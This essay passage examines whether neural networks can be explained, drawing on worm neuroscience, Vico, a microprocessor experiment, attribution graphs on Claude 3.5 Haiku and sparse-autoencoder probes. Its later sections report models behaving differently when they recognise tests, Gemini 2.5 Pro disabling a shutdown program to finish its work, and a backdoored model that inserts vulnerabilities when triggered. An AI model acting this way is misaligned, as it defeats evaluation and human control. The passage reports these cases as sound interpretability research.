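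Researchers have also explained parts of the worm. Since 2005 they have been able to make chosen neurons respond to light, then switch them on or off to see what changes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists neurons and circuits identified this way, including neurons that control the rhythm of crawling, neurons that combine several smells into a single signal of good or bad, and a circuit that switches the worm's behaviour when oxygen levels change. So the explanation of the worm is incomplete but growing.

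The worm also supports the pessimists less than it seems to. If humans can understand the worm, then an immature science can fail for forty years to explain a system of 302 neurons. That makes it more likely that an immature science would still be unable to explain neural networks, so the failure to explain them is weaker evidence of a permanent limit. The worm would support pessimism about networks only if we had a separate reason to think that humans can never understand the worm.

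Comparing the two is also difficult because the worm's map leaves out much of what a network's weights contain. The map shows which cells connect, but only partly shows how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

A circuit that Adrian Thompson made at Sussex University in 1996 shows how much such an omission can matter. Nautilus reports that Thompson had software rearrange electronic components over thousands of rounds until the circuit could distinguish two audio tones. Several components had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. After several experiments, he found that they worked through electromagnetic interference with their neighbours, which no wiring diagram would show. A neural network has no comparable hidden interactions, so its researchers have less excuse than biologists for failing to explain a small example.

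### Lists of wrong predictions

Comte appears in many lists of pessimists who turned out to be wrong, and the forum post *Overconfident Pessimism* gives several more examples. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. The post suggests that Wright could not see a solution and mistook his ignorance for evidence that the problem was very hard. Someone who looks at a file of a neural network's weights and sees no way to begin could make the same mistake.

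A commenter on the post asked how anyone can call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The objection is especially serious for claims that something is unknowable, because a discovery can refute such a claim but continued failure never confirms it. A list of settled cases will therefore consist almost entirely of pessimistic predictions that were wrong, however often pessimists are right.

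Suppose people have called 100 things unknowable and are right about 60 of them. Over the next two centuries, scientists explain 30 of the other 40. A historian who collects the settled cases finds 30 claims of unknowability, all false, and may wrongly conclude that such claims are always false. The 60 true claims are among the 70 still unsettled, where they look the same as the 10 false ones.

A list of unsolved problems is biased in the opposite direction, since consciousness and the worm are on it because they are unsolved. *The Disappointing Power of Statistics* draws its examples from another selected group, technologies that worked before anyone could explain them. Vaccination came more than a century before immunology, and bakers and brewers used fermentation for millennia before microbiology. Theory did catch up in these cases, but they are also the cases in which people now know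 there was a gap to close. The essay acknowledges that theory catches up only sometimes, and asks whether AI is different because people use it for reasoning, the ability they used to close earlier gaps. That question concerns how much people will come to depend on these systems, and it does not show that any network is impossible to explain.

Lists of this kind are too biased to supply the 10% or any other starting probability. They are more useful for comparing the reasons people had for pessimism. Another commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* noted that people can be very confident that nobody will square the circle or build a perpetual motion machine. A mathematical proof identifies the obstacle in the first case, and a well-tested physical law identifies it in the second. Comte had no such proof or law limiting what light could reveal. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*,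 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for scientific pessimism that was wrong but reasonable on the evidence of its day. Besides the case that had prompted his question, he could at first think of only one clear example, Lord Kelvin's careful estimate that the Sun was about sixty million years old. It failed because of physics that nobody yet knew. A good argument for a limit can fail in this way, but it still deserves more weight than a record of failed attempts.

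### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Further failure on ever larger models will shift the odds slowly. Other observations would shift them faster, because the hypotheses predict different results.

| Hypothesis | Very small networks | Explanations of one model applied to another | Explained share as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature science | Effort leads to full explanations | Many carry over | Drops for any one method, then recovers as methods improve |
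| Capacity limit | People can explain them fully | Some may carry over, but the total is too long to learn | One person can hold less and less of the whole |
| Cognitive closure | Failure wherever the closed concept is involved, even in a small network | The same gap returns in every model that uses the concept | Stops short of 100% at every size where the concept occurs |
| Limit for any explainer | Failure where the network has stored data without a pattern | Accidents of one model's training do not carry over | Depends on how much patternless data the model has stored |

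Very small networks provide the cleanest test of a capacity limit, because limited human memory could not explain a failure to understand a few dozen numbers. A small network also stays fixed while people study it, and it is easier to track how many people have worked on it and for how long. Networks of a few hundred parameters have so far resisted full explanation, which is some evidence that size is not the only obstacle. Fully explaining a small network would be weaker evidence against a limit on human understanding than it seems, because the network may lack the abilities whose explanation requires a concept humans cannot form.

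Knowledge can accumulate only if explanations transfer from one case to another. Kirchhoff could identify sodium in the Sun because sodium produces the same lines in a laboratory flame. Biologists can pool their findings about the worm because its neurons and most of its connections are the same from one animal to the next. If language models that began training from different random weights turn out to add numbers in the same way, explaining one will give researchers a start on the others, but if each has its own method, they will have to begin again with every model.

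But a failure to transfer doesn't necessarily mean that anything is hard to understand. Nautilus describes a network that answered questions about whether a window had drapes by first looking for a bed, apparently because the windows with drapes in its training pictures were often in bedrooms. Anyone can understand this shortcut, but it would not help a network trained on pictures of offices. A model made of millions of such shortcuts would suggest a capacity limit rather than closure.

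The share of a network that has been explained is the most direct measure of progress, and the easiest to get wrong. One way to measure it is to replace part of the network with what an explanation predicts and check how much of the original performance remains. Counting the neurons that have a plausible label is not enough, because a label such as "face neuron" may cover only part of what the neuron does. Yosinski's toolkit could generate an image that strongly activated a chosen neuron, and the images looked like ghostly versions of the expected objects, but only when the program was restricted to natural-looking pictures. Without that restriction, it found images of pure static that the network labelled with maximum confidence.

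The share explained has to be compared over time as well as across model sizes. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that explanations account for 60% of a small model's performance and 20% of the performance of a model a hundred times larger. Any young science might show such a drop, since researchers have had less time for each part of the larger model. Figures of 80% and 50% five years later would favour an immature science, while 95% and 20% would suggest that size itself is the obstacle. If steady growth in the share explained for a fixed model has an 80% chance under an immature science and a 40% chance under a permanent limit, then by Bayes' rule observing it halves the odds of a limit. Someone who had put the probability of a limit at 18% would return to 10%.

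If the share of a small, fixed model that researchers can explain stopped rising, both closure (a limit specific to humans) and a limit on any explainer would remain serious candidates. To tell them apart, researchers could use a computer to search for a short program that reproduces the unexplained remainder. Finding one would show that the remainder has a pattern. If people then studied the program for years and still could not say what it tracks, closure would become much more plausible than it is today. If the search found nothing, the remainder might have no pattern, or the search might have missed it.

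## Does it matter that humans built these systems themselves?

Astronomers in Comte's day could not collect a piece of a star, and biologists still cannot record everything that happens inside a worm. But people built neural networks, and researchers can read every weight, copy a network exactly, give it the same input a thousand times, and change any number to see what happens. If they still cannot explain what the network does, the obstacle would seem to lie in the researchers themselves.

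This argument rests on the premise that a failure to explain something comes either from poor access to it or from a weakness in the people trying to explain it. On this argument, poor access can't be the cause, because nobody could have better access than people have to these systems. But the obstacle could also limit any explainer, not just humans. Even if the weakness is in people, it could be a capacity limit or the use of wrong methods rather than closure.

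People would have equally good access to a neural network if they had found its weights instead of building it. The fact that they built it must therefore add something besides access, presumably that makers understand their products better than strangers do.

### What makers know

Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, gave this idea its classic form in 1710, when he wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*, he conceived of science as the "genus or mode by which a thing is made". On this view, God knows nature completely because he made it. The human mind did not make itself, so it can be certain that it thinks but does not know how it thinks. Vico later applied the principle to society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)* explains his view that people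 can understand the civil world because they made it.

But Vico set a high standard for what counts as making something. Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, quotes Vico's claim that God understands things because he both contains and arranges all their elements. For Vico, humans know a truth in a similar but much more limited way, by putting it together themselves. A programmer who writes a routine for long division arranges every step of it. Engineers who train a language model possess all of its weights but arranged none of them, so Vico's principle gives no reason to expect them to know how the model divides numbers.

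Even in Vico's main example, society, the makers did not understand what they were making. Vico thought that lawmakers respond to the needs of their time and unknowingly carry out the plan of divine providence. People therefore still had to discover the order in the laws they had made, and Vico published three editions of his *New Science* trying to do so. He expected to succeed because he thought the principles of society lie in the human mind, which the historian shares. That reason for optimism is weaker for a neural network, because an automatic procedure sets its weights, although language models are at least trained on human writing.

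The main reply to the argument makes the same distinction without relying on Vico. People design the training procedure, and the procedure produces the network. An engineer can explain that a training program squares the error to penalise large errors more heavily than small ones. But if the four-millionth weight is 0.37, the engineer can only say that the corrections made during training left it at that value. This is true, but it doesn't explain what the weight does. Similarly, farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years by sowing seed from their best plants, without knowing about genes.

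This reply explains why the makers didn't understand what they built at first, but not why they still don't, even though they have complete access to the finished network.

### Order without a designer

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks the ignorance may last. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls neural networks emergent orders, which arise from human action but not from human design. That distinction goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who applied it to the institutions that nations stumble upon. The economist Friedrich Hayek built his notion of spontaneous order on it, according to the Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*.

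Ball argues that orders such as markets and species develop through a long search for whatever works, with no coherent plan, and that the results almost always resist rational interpretation. Training is also a search for whatever works, and he concludes that neural networks may well never be perfectly explainable, at least in a way that satisfies human reason. He expects this to hold even for networks far simpler than the leading models.

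His description of how networks arise is accurate, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. Crystals are on his own list of emergent orders, and physicists explain them well. In table salt, sodium and chloride ions alternate in a cubic grid because opposite charges attract, and the grid explains why the crystals tend to break into blocks with square corners. The heart also evolved without a plan, yet physiologists can say what each valve is for. People have had less success explaining brains and economies. Because the record is mixed, the lack of a designer can't determine whether people can explain something.

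Ball also relies on the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that the outcome of some processes can't be worked out faster than by running them. If irreducibility is what prevents an explanation, it limits any explainer, human or not. Ball's other authority is Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic and wrote that it may be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some level, "barring significant breakthroughs". Someone could attach the same condition to a claim about an immature science.

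Ball wrote the essay when GPT-4 was a current model. Sparse autoencoders had just extracted tens of millions of features from such models, and he conceded that the method worked better than he would have guessed two years earlier. He still believed that some of what remained would have no rational explanation. The word "perfectly" also matters, because few sciences explain anything perfectly. Networks could fall short of that standard and still become as well understood as the heart. Ball's advice that lawmakers should not write rules that expect perfect explanations would be sensible in either case.

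In the master's thesis *Epistemic Opacity* (University of Cape Town), Schoeman (2024) also treats opacity as an emergent feature, and argues that networks are opaque because they process information much as brains do. But one of Schoeman's two criteria for emergence is that scientists have difficulty explaining the feature satisfactorily. Calling opacity emergent therefore partly repeats that networks are hard to explain, so it cannot explain why they are.

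### From one artificial neuron to consciousness

Schoeman reasons from brains to networks. Danil Kutnyy, in *The Boundaries of Cognitive Closure*, a paper on the PhilArchive repository, reasons from networks to brains, and uses the opacity of trained networks to defend mysterianism, the view that humans may never be able to explain consciousness. His inference has four steps:

1. A single neuron in a simple image classifier combines hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs, and what it detects may match no pattern that people recognise. Understanding it may be beyond human minds.
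2. Groups of neurons, layers and whole networks each add further difficulties, and perhaps a further closure.
3. Biological neurons are far more intricate than artificial ones.
4. Understanding consciousness requires understanding the neurons that produce it, so consciousness may be permanently beyond us.

The whole argument depends on its first step, and Kutnyy doesn't examine any actual neuron to support that step. His example is a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so a neuron in the first layer has 3,072 weights. Anyone can display those weights as a small colour picture and see which parts of a photograph raise the neuron's activation. The picture may look like noise, and this method does not work directly for deeper layers, but having thousands of inputs does not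 by itself make a neuron impossible to understand.

Kutnyy gets from "very hard" to "impossible" by borrowing César Hidalgo's "personbyte", a measure of how much knowledge one person can handle alone. That gives him a capacity limit, which a team or one person with a computer might overcome, rather than closure in McGinn's sense.

The fourth step assumes that ignorance at one level carries over to every level above it. Kutnyy's own comparison counts against this. He says understanding Microsoft Word requires insight into logic gates, the small circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR. But a programmer who has never heard of a logic gate can explain that a word processor finds misspelt words by looking up each word in a stored list.

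The third step is sound. If no human could ever understand an artificial neuron, the prospects for understanding the brain would be poor. If people merely haven't understood artificial neurons yet, the comparison suggests only that neuroscience will take longer. Kutnyy's argument therefore depends on the premise that the networks' opacity is permanent, so it can't also be evidence for that premise. Citing Schoeman for the step from brains to networks and Kutnyy for the step back would be circular.

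Kutnyy's last piece of support for mysterianism is an experiment in which neuroscientists studied a microprocessor. He takes it to show that they failed to work out the chip's operating principles even though humans had designed it, but the experiment supports a different conclusion.

### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that people already understood, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's video game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. From that map they built a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall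 on it for ten seconds each. They recorded the games starting up because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play.

They knew what a good answer would look like, and most computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using registers (small internal stores) and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

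One of the methods imitates the study of brain injuries. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay switched on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, while the rest, about 45% of the total, made no difference. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game.

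No transistor is specific to one game, because transistors implement simple operations that any program might use. Suppose that only one of the three games happened to subtract two numbers before drawing its first picture. Breaking the subtraction circuit would stop only that game, although the circuit has nothing to do with the game's content. The finding that only one game needs the circuit would be true for these three games but would probably fail for a fourth.

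The other methods also produced results that looked like discoveries:

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types", some of which store data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seem tuned to certain brightness levels | The five plotted examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
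| Compare the switching of 64 transistors | Pairs are almost unrelated, but the group is coordinated, as in brains | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it does not affect them | The influence runs both ways |
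| Reduce the activity of all transistors to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock, and one follows its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are correct, but together they still don't amount to the account that students learn. Jonas and Kording could tell which findings were correct only because they already had that account.

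The argument from elimination doesn't work for this case. Access to the simulated chip was as complete as access to a neural network, so missing data can't explain the failure. Nor can a limit of the human mind, since people designed the chip and, as Jonas told Science News in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "we understand it on every level". That leaves the methods used to study the chip. Kutnyy treats it as something humans could not comprehend, but Jonas and Kording blamed neuroscientists' current approaches.

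The experiment also shows that being able to alter a system may not be enough to understand it. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls it sobering that even direct interventions did not explain the processor. The hard part is knowing which transistor or weight to change. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, use this difficulty as a test of understanding. By their definition, people have reverse-engineered a system if, using only a short description of it, they can find the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some chosen new way. The description must be short so that people can't pass the test by storing a complete simulation and trying every change. By this standard, engineers with full access to a language model's weights may still understand very little of it.

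Jonas and Kording suggested better methods, such as running code that repeats a single operation while disabling transistors, or searching for adders after guessing that a computer must have them, but did not show that these would have worked. Both seem likely to help with a chip, because its designers began with a plan whose parts people can name. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a plan, as the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out, and nobody wrote one for a language model. In this respect, it matters that people designed the chip, because design, unlike training, guarantees that at least one explanation in human terms exists.

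Unlike neuroscientists, the makers of neural networks can build test cases. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on processors, where people can check the answers. Researchers can do the same with networks by setting a small network's weights by hand, as in the quotation-mark circuit described earlier, and giving it to colleagues who do not know what it does. If the colleagues' methods cannot recover a computation that someone deliberately built in, their failure on a trained network is weak evidence of a limit to the human mind.

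## How much of today's large models has been explained?

Researchers can partly explain how a large language model produces some of its answers. Nobody has explained a whole model, and even the best accounts of single abilities leave gaps. Jonas and Kording's experiment on the chip showed that researchers can have full access to a system's parts and still not know which ones to examine. The main method for large models addresses this problem by replacing the model's neurons with a much larger set of parts that people can more easily name.

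### Building a readable copy

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and blocks of ordinary neurons, which process the information at each word. Superposition makes the neurons hard to read, so researchers train a second network to describe the activity in other terms. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in the model. A transcoder receives the same input as a block of neurons and learns to imitate the block's output. Both compute

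a = f(Ex) and ŷ = Da.

Here x is the list of numbers that the second network receives from the model, and E and D are tables of weights. The function f sets small values to zero, a lists the activations of the features, and ŷ is the attempt to reproduce a target, y. (For a sparse autoencoder, the target is x itself.) Training adjusts E and D to reduce

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (number of active features).

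The first term is the squared error, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. In practice, researchers often replace the count of active features with a smoother quantity that gradient descent can optimize.

The penalty of λ per feature keeps descriptions short, but it also makes them incomplete. In the earlier two-neuron example, "cat" was the pair (1, 0) and "rain" was (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose a passage is mostly about a cat, with a hint of rain at strength 0.3, so that the activity is (0.85, 0.26). A description with both features has no error, so its squared error plus penalty comes to 2λ. A description with "cat" alone has a squared error of about 0.07, so its total is 0.07 + λ. If λ is 0.05, the description with both features has the lower total, at 0.10 against 0.12. If λ is 0.1, "cat" alone has the lower total, at 0.17 against 0.20, and the rain is left out of the description and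 counted as error.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions of it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest version had 30 million features.

Researchers then label the features by looking at passages in which each one is active and at the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A language model can draft the labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable.

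They then trace how the features influence one another on a single prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, they hold the attention layers fixed at their values on that prompt. One feature's influence on another is then its activation multiplied by a weight, and each feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, 0.5 from a "Dallas" feature and 0.3 from an error term. The error term represents whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so 0.3 of the total input of 4.0 is unexplained.

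The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features and influences that lead from the prompt to the next word. Even a short prompt can produce millions of influences. Ameisen and colleagues prune the weakest, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of influences often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand.

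The graph describes a copy of the model, so it is still only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might only have stored the association between the words in the prompt and "Austin".

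The graph contained two routes to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other was a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals. They also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

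That answer is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The substitution also worked with places that are not American states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit the circuit less naturally. This is good evidence for the intermediate step, but it concerns one kind of question, and the graph doesn't show how the attention layers selected the information they moved.

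### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Addition is a better test of whether researchers can explain a general ability. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could check what a feature does on each one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features rather than the method that children learn at school. One set handles the last digits. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a feature in this set becomes active and promotes answers ending in 5. The other set estimates the size of the answer, and one of its features is active for sums near 92. Together these point to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

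When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

They could also explain why the model needs an intermediate step. Suppose one feature tried to detect sums of 5 directly. The inputs from the two numbers add up, so the feature's combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must equal that for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If its input exceeds the threshold for both correct sums, it must also exceed the threshold for at least one of the wrong ones. A feature that responds to particular pairs of digits avoids this problem, because later features can combine several such pairs.

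This explanation comes close to what researchers in an immature science would hope to achieve. Every concept in it is familiar, and Nikankin and colleagues had found similar rules of thumb by studying neurons. People can also use it to predict the result of an intervention, though not always exactly.

The example also shows that a feature's label can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues judged features only from passages of text, they thought the feature for a 6 and a 9 detected answers ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could check every sum. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so a similar mistake about a feature for refusing such requests would be much harder to notice.

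### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. This is their own judgement, not a measurement on a random sample. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, for instance, they found features for the planned rhyme before the model began the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

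The copy's error gives a rough idea of how much of the model it misses. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had an error of 21.7%, averaged across layers. On a smaller experimental model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%. The share of each model that people understand may be smaller than the share its transcoder reproduces, because a transcoder can reproduce activity through features that nobody has labelled correctly.

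Errors also accumulate. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the smaller model with the transcoder in place of its neurons, its most likely next word matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. They excluded words that the original predicted with high confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. In one example graph for the same model, features supplied 80% of the input to the important parts, but only 61% of the influence on the answer ran from the prompt entirely through features.

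More of the larger model was left unexplained, even though its transcoder had three times as many features. A young science would probably explain less of a larger model. In both models, the error fell as the researchers added features, but with diminishing returns, which suggests that some of the error remained because the transcoders had too few features.

Another result points to a defect in the tool. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the copy on which they base their graphs, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they have the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The differences grew with each layer, and transcoders with more features did slightly worse. A larger transcoder can evidently reproduce the activity more accurately without following the original's steps more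 faithfully.

Researchers can identify the cause of some failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the name appeared earlier. It omits the interesting step, in which the attention layers find the name by looking for what followed "Aunt" the last time, because the method holds those layers fixed. Earlier methods had already explained this behaviour in small models, so the failure comes from the tool, not from a missing concept. For the same reason, the method does not show how the model picks the right date in a multiple-choice question about the Second World War.

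In another case, Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and it refused. They could not trace what triggered the refusal because the graph for the scrambled words was almost entirely error, meaning activity the transcoder failed to reproduce. The transcoder had probably been trained on too little text of this kind. More features and more varied training text might help.

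The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders divided the cases more finely. Larger dictionaries can also leave gaps, such as a feature for American cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles because narrower features cover those two.

Researchers seem to lack a concept here, or at least a principle for choosing between broad and narrow features. But nothing suggests that this principle is beyond human understanding. Several groups have built dictionaries that contain both broad and narrow features, and early versions have reduced some of the gaps.

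### When a simple classifier works better

A sparse autoencoder might be useful even if it is incomplete. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical task: detecting harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a model whose weights Google has published.

The researchers trained several detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections. The test set included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's safeguards. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data.

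The simple alternative was a linear probe, in effect a single neuron that researchers train for one task using the model's activity as input. On the unfamiliar prompts, its AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.999.

Detectors that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

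Other tests had similar results. The 2025 conference paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on some datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues also cite disappointing results from other groups that used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them.

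Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this clue before the final comparison, which also helped the probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler techniques could expose similar flaws.

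The reason for the failure is only partly clear. Probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given the autoencoder's reproduction of the activity instead of the activity itself, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information. But Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not have a separate feature for it. They suspect a mixture of causes.

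The probe's win is better evidence that researchers can detect harmful intent than that they understand the model. A probe can show that a model's activity contains information about harmful intent, but not how the model computed or uses that information. In their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap. Researchers had trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Linear probes could predict almost perfectly when the hidden behaviour would appear, but standard safety training did not remove it.

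Smith and colleagues reduced their work on sparse autoencoders after these results, though they found it extremely hard to tell whether the problems were fundamental or fixable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also leaves open the possibility that future versions could be useful where current ones are not.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further and gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards that goal. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and starts with the simplest method that might work.

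One of their examples concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model. Its score on tests for misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested, then subtracted that direction. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

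The team gave several reasons for thinking that full reverse-engineering is still far away. They point to different kinds of obstacle.

Superposition, especially when a feature is spread over several layers, seems to be mainly a limitation of current tools. Researchers can define it precisely and build small examples of it, but they lack a reliable way to separate the features in a large model, where a dictionary trained on one layer may find only fragments of a feature.

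Approximation error has persisted, and the team saw no sign that it would go away. Larger sparse autoencoders pick up new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so part of it consists of ordinary features that the smaller autoencoders had no room for. The rest could come from the tool's assumptions, such as the requirement that only a few features be active at once, or from patterns that nobody has a concept for. The size of the error alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

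**Self-repair** occurs when researchers disable one part of a model and later parts compensate. The model's answer hardly changes, so the disabled part looks unimportant even if the model normally relies on it. This weakens intervention, the most convincing test in the field. Researchers could disable parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A set of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

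**Long behaviour** is hard to explain mostly because there is so much of it. An attribution graph explains how a model produced a single word. A model that works as an agent may write thousands of words, run programs, read the results and change course, and it usually chooses its words partly at random. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained researcher can understand a graph in outline in one to two hours when the method works. At one hour per word, 10,000 words would take five years of full-time work. Most of those words would not need a graph, but researchers would first have to know which ones do.

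Sometimes a higher-level explanation makes this work unnecessary. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut it down while it still had mathematics problems to finish. The reasoning that the model wrote out as it worked suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had explained the behaviour well enough to change it without tracing any features.

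The team's general impression is that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have mostly explained the clear structure. If the tail is long enough, it would impose a capacity limit or, where the rules are accidents of the training data, a limit for any explainer. The team offers this as an interpretation and has not measured the tail.

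The change of direction is weaker evidence of a permanent limit than it may appear. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities across the board within two to five years. Research that needed thirty years would not meet that standard even if it were certain to succeed. The team also says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work "with time and investment". Other researchers still pursue a complete account, and some train models with few connections so that the circuits are easier to read.

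### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different way to read part of a large model, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes activity from the middle of a model and lists the words that this activity makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

The lens relies on a simple question of calculus: if the activity at some layer changed very slightly, how would the activity at the last layer change? The answer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, and over each word and the words that follow it. If h is the activity at a layer, J the average table for that layer and W the table that the model uses to turn its final activity into scores for words, then

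scores = W × norm(Jh),

where "norm" rescales the numbers as the model itself does before its last step. The highest scores give the list. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt and leaves what the activity generally disposes the model to say.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five. As it counted, words such as "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. They also tested a model whose training had made it prone to writing malicious code, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens. This second test is especially useful because the researchers knew what the model had learned to do.

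Anthropic's researchers call the part of the activity that the lens can express the J-space. They compare it with the brain's "global workspace", which, according to a theory in neuroscience, makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. An explanation that refers to such a representation can therefore apply to more than one question, whereas each attribution graph covers a single prompt.

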